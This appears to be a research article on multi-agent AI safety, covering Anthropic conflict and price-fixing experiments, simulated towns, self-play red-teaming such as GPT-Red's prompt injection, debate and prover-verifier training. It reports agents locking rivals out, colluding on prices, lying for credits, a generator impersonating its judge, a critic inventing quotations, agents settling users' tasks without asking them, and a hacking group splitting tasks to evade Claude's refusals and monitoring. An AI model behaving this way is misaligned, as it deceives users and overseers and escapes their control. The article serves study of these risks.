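| Withdrawal | All but one of the agents give up |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to settle the conflict |
| No settlement | The conflict is still going on after four hours |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. About 60% of these two models' episodes were settled by force, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*, and dozens more were never settled. Anthropic shows the remaining shares only in a chart.

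In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. They apologised in shared files, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had itself "behaved badly".

### What the truces leave out

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often succeeded in locking the others out, and the 98% figure includes some of these episodes, in which the agents then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that restraint does not simply rise with capability, and that a more capable model may use force sooner. Still, the newer models (Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models) were better at ending conflicts, even those they had been quick to start, and settled most of them within two hours.

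Anthropic suspects that a good outcome depends partly on whether an agent considers how others will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It also depends on whether the agent will stop and ask a person when its instructions are unclear. Stopping to ask may conflict with developers' desire for capable agents to finish long jobs without supervision.

Some social skills improved more steadily. In another test, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could find this out only by noticing contradictions. When that rate was higher, Mythos 5's accuracy at choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

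In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid looking as if it had picked the measurements to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users lost their task this way. At least two users were bound to be disappointed because the tasks were incompatible, but the problem is that the agents decided which two without asking any of the users.

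The same commentary notes that Anthropic supplied both the conflicting tasks and the administrator rights, which rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic says behavior it saw in a real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details. The agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may have made a truce easier, since each agent heard arguments it might have made itself. Mythos 5 might do worse against another company's model.

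### Price-fixing by the third round

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

Suppose three sellers share 12 customers, who always buy from the cheapest. Each item costs the seller 10. If all three charge 16, each sells four items and makes a profit of 24. A seller that cuts its price to 15 gets all 12 customers and makes 60. But if the others cut their prices too, the price can fall until nobody earns much. The sellers would all do better by agreeing to keep the price high.

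When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

A public list can be enough to support collusion, because rivals see a price cut immediately and can respond in the next round. But sellers with identical costs may also reach the same price through ordinary competition. A price well above 10 would show collusion, but Anthropic does not report how high the price was. The result with the private channel is more convincing because the agents stated what they were doing.

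The Claude agents had already learned in training that price wars hurt sellers, so they didn't need the hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error that the pricing algorithms took to learn to collude.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a shared system that could handle only a limited number, and they could not communicate. They wrote programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often may help a single agent, but it clogs the system when every agent does it.

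An agent's choice depends on its model, the text it has read and the software that connects it to its tools. If all three are similar, many agents are likely to choose the same action, even from thousands of options. The choices of people in the same job usually vary more because they bring different experience.

Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of choosing a bad plan. On average, one agent will choose badly, whether or not their choices are related. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten choose badly is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always make the same choice, the chance is one in ten. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this difference, because the failure rate would be 10% in both cases.

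Anthropic saw this similarity in several other tests. Although the agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's reward. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

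Duplicated effort can also have other causes. When Anthropic had parallel agents try to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The task left every agent with the same next step, so a more varied group might also have duplicated work.

A shared forum could help agents avoid some of these failures by agreeing on rules, such as how often to send requests. Anthropic also expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation is more worried, because many copies of a model could misbehave at once if a popular website or a company's shared code contains something that triggers it, even if the model has no lasting harmful goal. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different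 family.

### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Emergence AI ran longer simulations with models from several companies. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them vote on laws, write blogs and pay each other, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out.

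Four of the towns used one model each, and the fifth used all four. In the table, the crime total for Grok comes from Angelo (2026) in Fortune, and those for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Gizmodo. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Survivors, out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
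| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 180 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent some, when the town's records showed that it still had credits. Claude's agents had more time to lie than those in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, which died out early.

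*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied the released logs and found that the agents in the Grok town seem to have died from lack of energy rather than crime. The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes and lost no agents. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so both towns had roughly 45 crimes a day.

The instructions also encouraged some of the violence. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain "influence", one of the agents' needs. They also stated that violence was criminal, but nobody punished crimes. One agent, Anchor, was assigned to create "productive conflict", and its suggested methods included "physical confrontations".

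Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town, using a later Grok model for every agent. One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. When they introduced punishments, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, and its instructions asked for conflict.

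Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the Emergence researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had time to evolve distinct personalities. Anchor's behavior suggests a simpler explanation, that an agent told to cause conflict did so. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues had adjusted their town to make crime more rewarding, and they were testing a rule-enforcement system they had designed themselves. Anchor's instructions also can't explain everything that happened in the original towns. The Claude town had an Anchor too, but no crimes occurred there. In the mixed town, the Gemini agent playing Anchor committed three crimes, while two other Gemini agents committed 216.

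Akkil and colleagues argue that the surrounding population changes how a model behaves. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. However, Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed town, not including Anchor. Comparing the same roles in both towns would be a fairer test.

Chance also affects the results. In three runs of the rebuilt town with identical rules and no enforcement, crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from 2 to 7. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each setup several times and got broadly similar outcomes, but they report only one run of each in detail. They used the companies' cheaper models and don't claim to rank the models. Their design can support the claim that the same rules and roles may produce very different societies with different models, but it is too weak to show how much more violent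 one model is than another, or that living among other models made Grok more peaceful.

### From encounters back to training

An agent's behavior in one of these encounters affects later models only if it influences their training or changes which models people use. Studies provide some evidence about parts of this feedback loop, but none of them traces a behavior through the whole loop.

Models might learn to form groups from written records of earlier ones. Anderson thinks accounts of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents will almost certainly appear in future training data. At least some OpenAI models also encountered the group behind it during their own training. He doesn't expect this incident to have a large effect, but if similar ones keep happening, each generation of models could become more inclined to form such groups. He has no measurements of this effect and describes parts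 of his argument as speculative.

Users could also favor the agents that win. In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe it, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real goods for 69 employees and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better deals, but those with weaker ones didn't notice. A later experiment, Project Swap, found that the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. People who don't realise they got a poor deal have no reason to switch, so the pressure to choose winning agents may come mainly from published comparisons such as Vending-Bench Arena, or from companies that make enough deals to see a pattern. That pressure would favor dishonesty only if dishonesty helped agents get better deals, which these results don't show.

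Developers can also change how a model handles conflict from one release to the next. The change between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 was large, but its cause is unclear. Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether the truces in its experiments arose by themselves or because it had trained its models to cooperate, a question raised in a LessWrong post. In the clearest case of a developer responding to such behavior, Anthropic dropped the business training for Opus 4.8. Dropping it selected against dishonesty that may have helped the previous model win.

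## Can training agents against each other make AI safer?

Competition rewards an agent for finding its rival's weaknesses. Developers can use this by training a second model to find the first one's faults. In the main experiments so far, the second model tries to draw out harmful replies, argues against the first model's answers in front of a judge, or tries to pass off wrong answers as right ones. Other researchers have looked for training environments in which agents learn caution or obedience because those behaviors are rewarded.

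### Attackers and defenders

Safety training often uses a fixed set of harmful requests, and a model can learn to refuse those while still complying with new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model to play both attacker and defender.

The attacker is meant to rewrite each request so that a harmful one hides its harm and a harmless one looks suspicious but stays harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The table shows the defender's score if each part of the reward is worth one point.

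| Request | Defender's reply | For avoiding harm | For refusing only when it should | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's score in this game is the exact opposite of the defender's. The game must include harmless requests, because a defender that received only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

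Liu and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible request. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can then guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so its equilibrium score can't be lower than that. If some request drew a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would gain by sending it, so the two would not be in equilibrium. But "safe" here means whatever the judge model accepts, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. Even a perfect judge doesn't guarantee a robust agent. KataGo trained by self-play at Go, where the rules determine the winner exactly, and still had a serious weakness.

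In practice, the method helped but didn't come close to the guarantee. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies 74% of the time before training. Training against fixed attacks cut this to 51%, and self-play cut it to 37%. Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic made up no more than 30% of its attacks.

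The defender can still become too cautious. When Liu and colleagues started from a Llama model without its usual safety training, harmful replies fell from 99% to 24%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99% to 81%.

### When the attacker runs out of ideas

Several later systems build on Self-RedTeam. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate networks for the attacker and the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter defender becomes more robust when it trains against a larger attacker. In *DACE* (2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues try to keep the attacker from settling on a few tricks and the defender from forgetting how to resist old ones. Both problems also affected older co-evolution experiments.

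MAGIC's attacker had the first problem. At training step 150, its attacks succeeded 44% of the time on average against four models it had not trained with. By step 300, the success rate had dropped to 14%, below the 33% for a model with no attack training.

DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of request, and rewards the attacker for using the less-used of the 120 cells. Its attacker succeeded 68% of the time against the same four models. In the last 15 training steps, its attacks reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, but they were very unevenly spread. Allowing for that, they were only slightly more varied than MAGIC's, equivalent to about 32 equally common kinds of attack compared with about 29.

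To prevent forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and replays them to the defender. It estimates the chance that a stored attack still works as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s is the number of times it has succeeded and f the number of times it has failed. An attack that has worked once gets 2/3, and if the defender then resists it, the estimate falls to 1/2. Both counts shrink each round, so old evidence gradually matters less. The program also allows for uncertainty when it picks attacks to replay, so it sometimes retests ones it knows little about.

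The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, an outside attacker tries ten strategies for each request, spreading each attack over several messages. The attacker succeeds on a request if any of the ten strategies works.

| Training | Harmful replies to disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Multi-message attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.9% |
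| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 99.4% | 79.1% |

DACE's attackers succeeded only 1.6–3.4% of the time against the defender from the same round of training. But an outside attacker that used several messages succeeded on 79% of requests, much as outside attackers beat KataGo.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has used attacker-defender self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes.

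In each round, the attacker may change one such item or a small set of files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted instructions. The defender earns a reward for ignoring them and finishing its original task, so it can't earn it by refusing to work.

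Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses rewarded it for studying each one before attacking.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one exercise modelled on a public hacking competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one particularly difficult class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It did less well on some attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between 50% and 89% of attacks.

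This is the clearest public example of co-evolution improving a leading model, although it improved the model's security rather than its general ability. GPT-5.6 also learned from GPT-Red's attacks without taking part in the self-play that produced GPT-Red. The 4% test used the same attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. OpenAI could run a harder test by training a new attacker specifically against GPT-5.6, which is how researchers found the weaknesses in KataGo's defences.

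### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge may be less capable than the model it judges, and this will become more common as models improve. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. Two models argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. The hope is that a judge who could not solve a problem can still recognise a mistake when one of the models points it out.

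Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style maths problems. One Gemini model played both a generator, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A smaller Gemini model, which did not learn during training, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes favored the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

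For comparison, the researchers trained a generator with the same judge but no critic. It learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments to its solutions written to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A model that trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

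(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points is a small improvement, and the stability is probably more valuable. Where nobody knows the true answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. In preliminary trials, critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic, which suggests that the two roles need to train together.

But the critic also learned to persuade instead of inform. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words, though this also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often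 believed them. Letting the generator reply partly offset this.

The reward influenced the agents' behavior more than the instructions did. The researchers usually told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned nothing for this and eventually almost stopped. The same effect can also help safety. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because right answers were easier to defend.

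Maths problems have definite answers, and a small model may have different weaknesses from a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Some judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Others heard from a single adviser arguing for one side, which might be the wrong one.

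| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but the mixed results are a reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles, and debate helped the weaker model judge answers in three of the pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

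Neither of these experiments trained the debaters to win. They show how useful a model's arguments are before it can learn the judge's weaknesses, so the results might be worse after the kind of training Kenton and colleagues used.

### Answers that a weaker model can check

A model trained only to get the right answer may write solutions that people find hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check.

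A large model, the prover, plays two roles. It should write correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role, and in both cases a smaller model, the verifier, should accept them as correct. The verifier learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Training alternates between the two models, and the verifier also trains on solutions from earlier rounds, which should keep it able to detect the kinds of wrong solution it has already seen.

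Suppose the verifier gives each solution a score v from 0 to 1. A simple reward that meets the researchers' conditions is v if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't, however convincing it is. For a solution that scores 0.8, a helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −1 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, it gets the reverse.

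Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong solution that any prover could write. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory behind these games assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. Researchers can't guarantee that a neural network will do this, and they can test it only against attacks they have thought of or attackers they have trained.

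As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had acted as verifier, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Since one network plays both roles, the training that makes its honest answers clearer also makes it better at deceiving people. A developer would have to keep users from bringing out the sneaky role.

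The training also makes the prover less accurate. It got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid this by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. On a similar set of problems, their system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the older method scored 22.3%. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

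These games work only if the roles stay opposed. The helpful prover could start putting a certain phrase in its correct solutions, and the verifier could learn to look for the phrase instead of checking the maths. Both would score well, but the solutions would be no clearer to a person. The sneaky prover should prevent this, since it can copy the phrase and make it useless as a signal. If it had a reason to leave the phrase alone, the verifier would look more reliable than it was.

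The same problem can arise between attackers and defenders. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) makes the attacker's gain the defender's loss, so the two can't both improve their scores by settling on useless behavior such as obvious attacks and easy refusals. This removes the incentive to cooperate only if nothing else affects the scores. Self-RedTeam, for example, also rewards both roles for formatting their answers correctly. That is probably harmless, but the pricing algorithms show that agents with partly shared interests can end up competing less without being told to.

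### Designing the world the agents train in

Richard Ngo, whose claims about the dangers of training agents together appear earlier, has also suggested ways to make it safer. One is to reward obedience. Suppose agent A is more powerful than agent B but sees less of their surroundings, and the two share a goal. A will do better if it follows B's instructions, so training should favor obedience to a weaker agent. The hope is that A would later obey people too. But A obeys because B knows more, and it might stop once it can observe as much as B does.

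Ngo's second idea is to start agents in a complex, competitive world and move them to simpler, safer tasks once they are intelligent. His third concerns groups of agents that can do far more together than any member can alone. Developers could make such a group less capable without retraining any agents, by removing members or limiting how they communicate.

Ngo presented these ideas as tentative and did not test them. Limiting communication may be particularly hard. In more recent work, OpenAI's agents found ways to exchange messages when they had no tool for it, and Anthropic's simulated sellers matched prices by reading a public list.

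Researchers have made more progress on learned group norms, which Ngo considers another promising use of multi-agent training. In 2022 Raphael Köster, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues published simulations in which agents looked for berries, including a poisonous kind that took time to do harm. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when others punished them for eating them. They did better still when the group also punished eating a harmless kind, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules. The simulations show that groups of simple agents can learn to enforce rules, including pointless ones.

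Drone racing provides a test on real hardware. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones trained in a league against opponents that included their own past versions and drones trained by other methods. They learned to block opponents, but also to give way when overtaking was unsafe and to allow for the disturbed air behind another drone. At speeds of up to 22 metres per second, they collided half as often as drones trained alone and had competitive lap times. They also finished more than 90% of their races against expert human pilots, whom they had not raced in training.

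League training is likely to teach caution when carelessness hurts the careless agent, but much less likely to when it hurts someone else. A drone that crashes is unlikely to win, so racing rewards avoiding collisions, whereas a seller that lies to its suppliers may make more money. The Robotics & Perception Group at the University of Zurich, which worked with Google DeepMind on the drone-racing project, concludes that robots will learn to share space safely through demanding interaction, not through "isolated safety constraints", but that claim is broader than the experiment supports.

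### Testing models in groups

Dividing work among agents can help attackers get past safeguards, and the Cooperative AI Foundation gives a real example. In 2025, a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Claude for a spying campaign. The hackers had Claude break the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave these to different subagents, which got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

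Single-agent results can still provide a baseline. Suppose an agent working alone breaks a rule in 2% of runs. If ten such agents acted independently, at least one would break it in

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of group runs. A much higher rate would suggest that the agents were leading each other astray. A lower rate could mean that they were restraining each other, or just that they tended to break the rule in the same runs.

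Tests should also include partners from other developers, given the Hanabi results, and opponents trained specifically to exploit the model. Both kinds of test are more informative if the developer runs them on two versions of a model that differ only in whether they received a particular piece of multi-agent training. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 came close to this, but the two models differed in other ways too.

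Developers have published few such tests in their system cards, the reports released with new models. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. In that card, Anthropic puts its multi-agent section under capabilities, with tests of how well teams of agents search the web and write software. The alignment chapter covers honesty, misuse and evading safeguards, but has no section on how groups of agents behave. Anthropic published its experiments on sabotage and price-fixing separately the following month.
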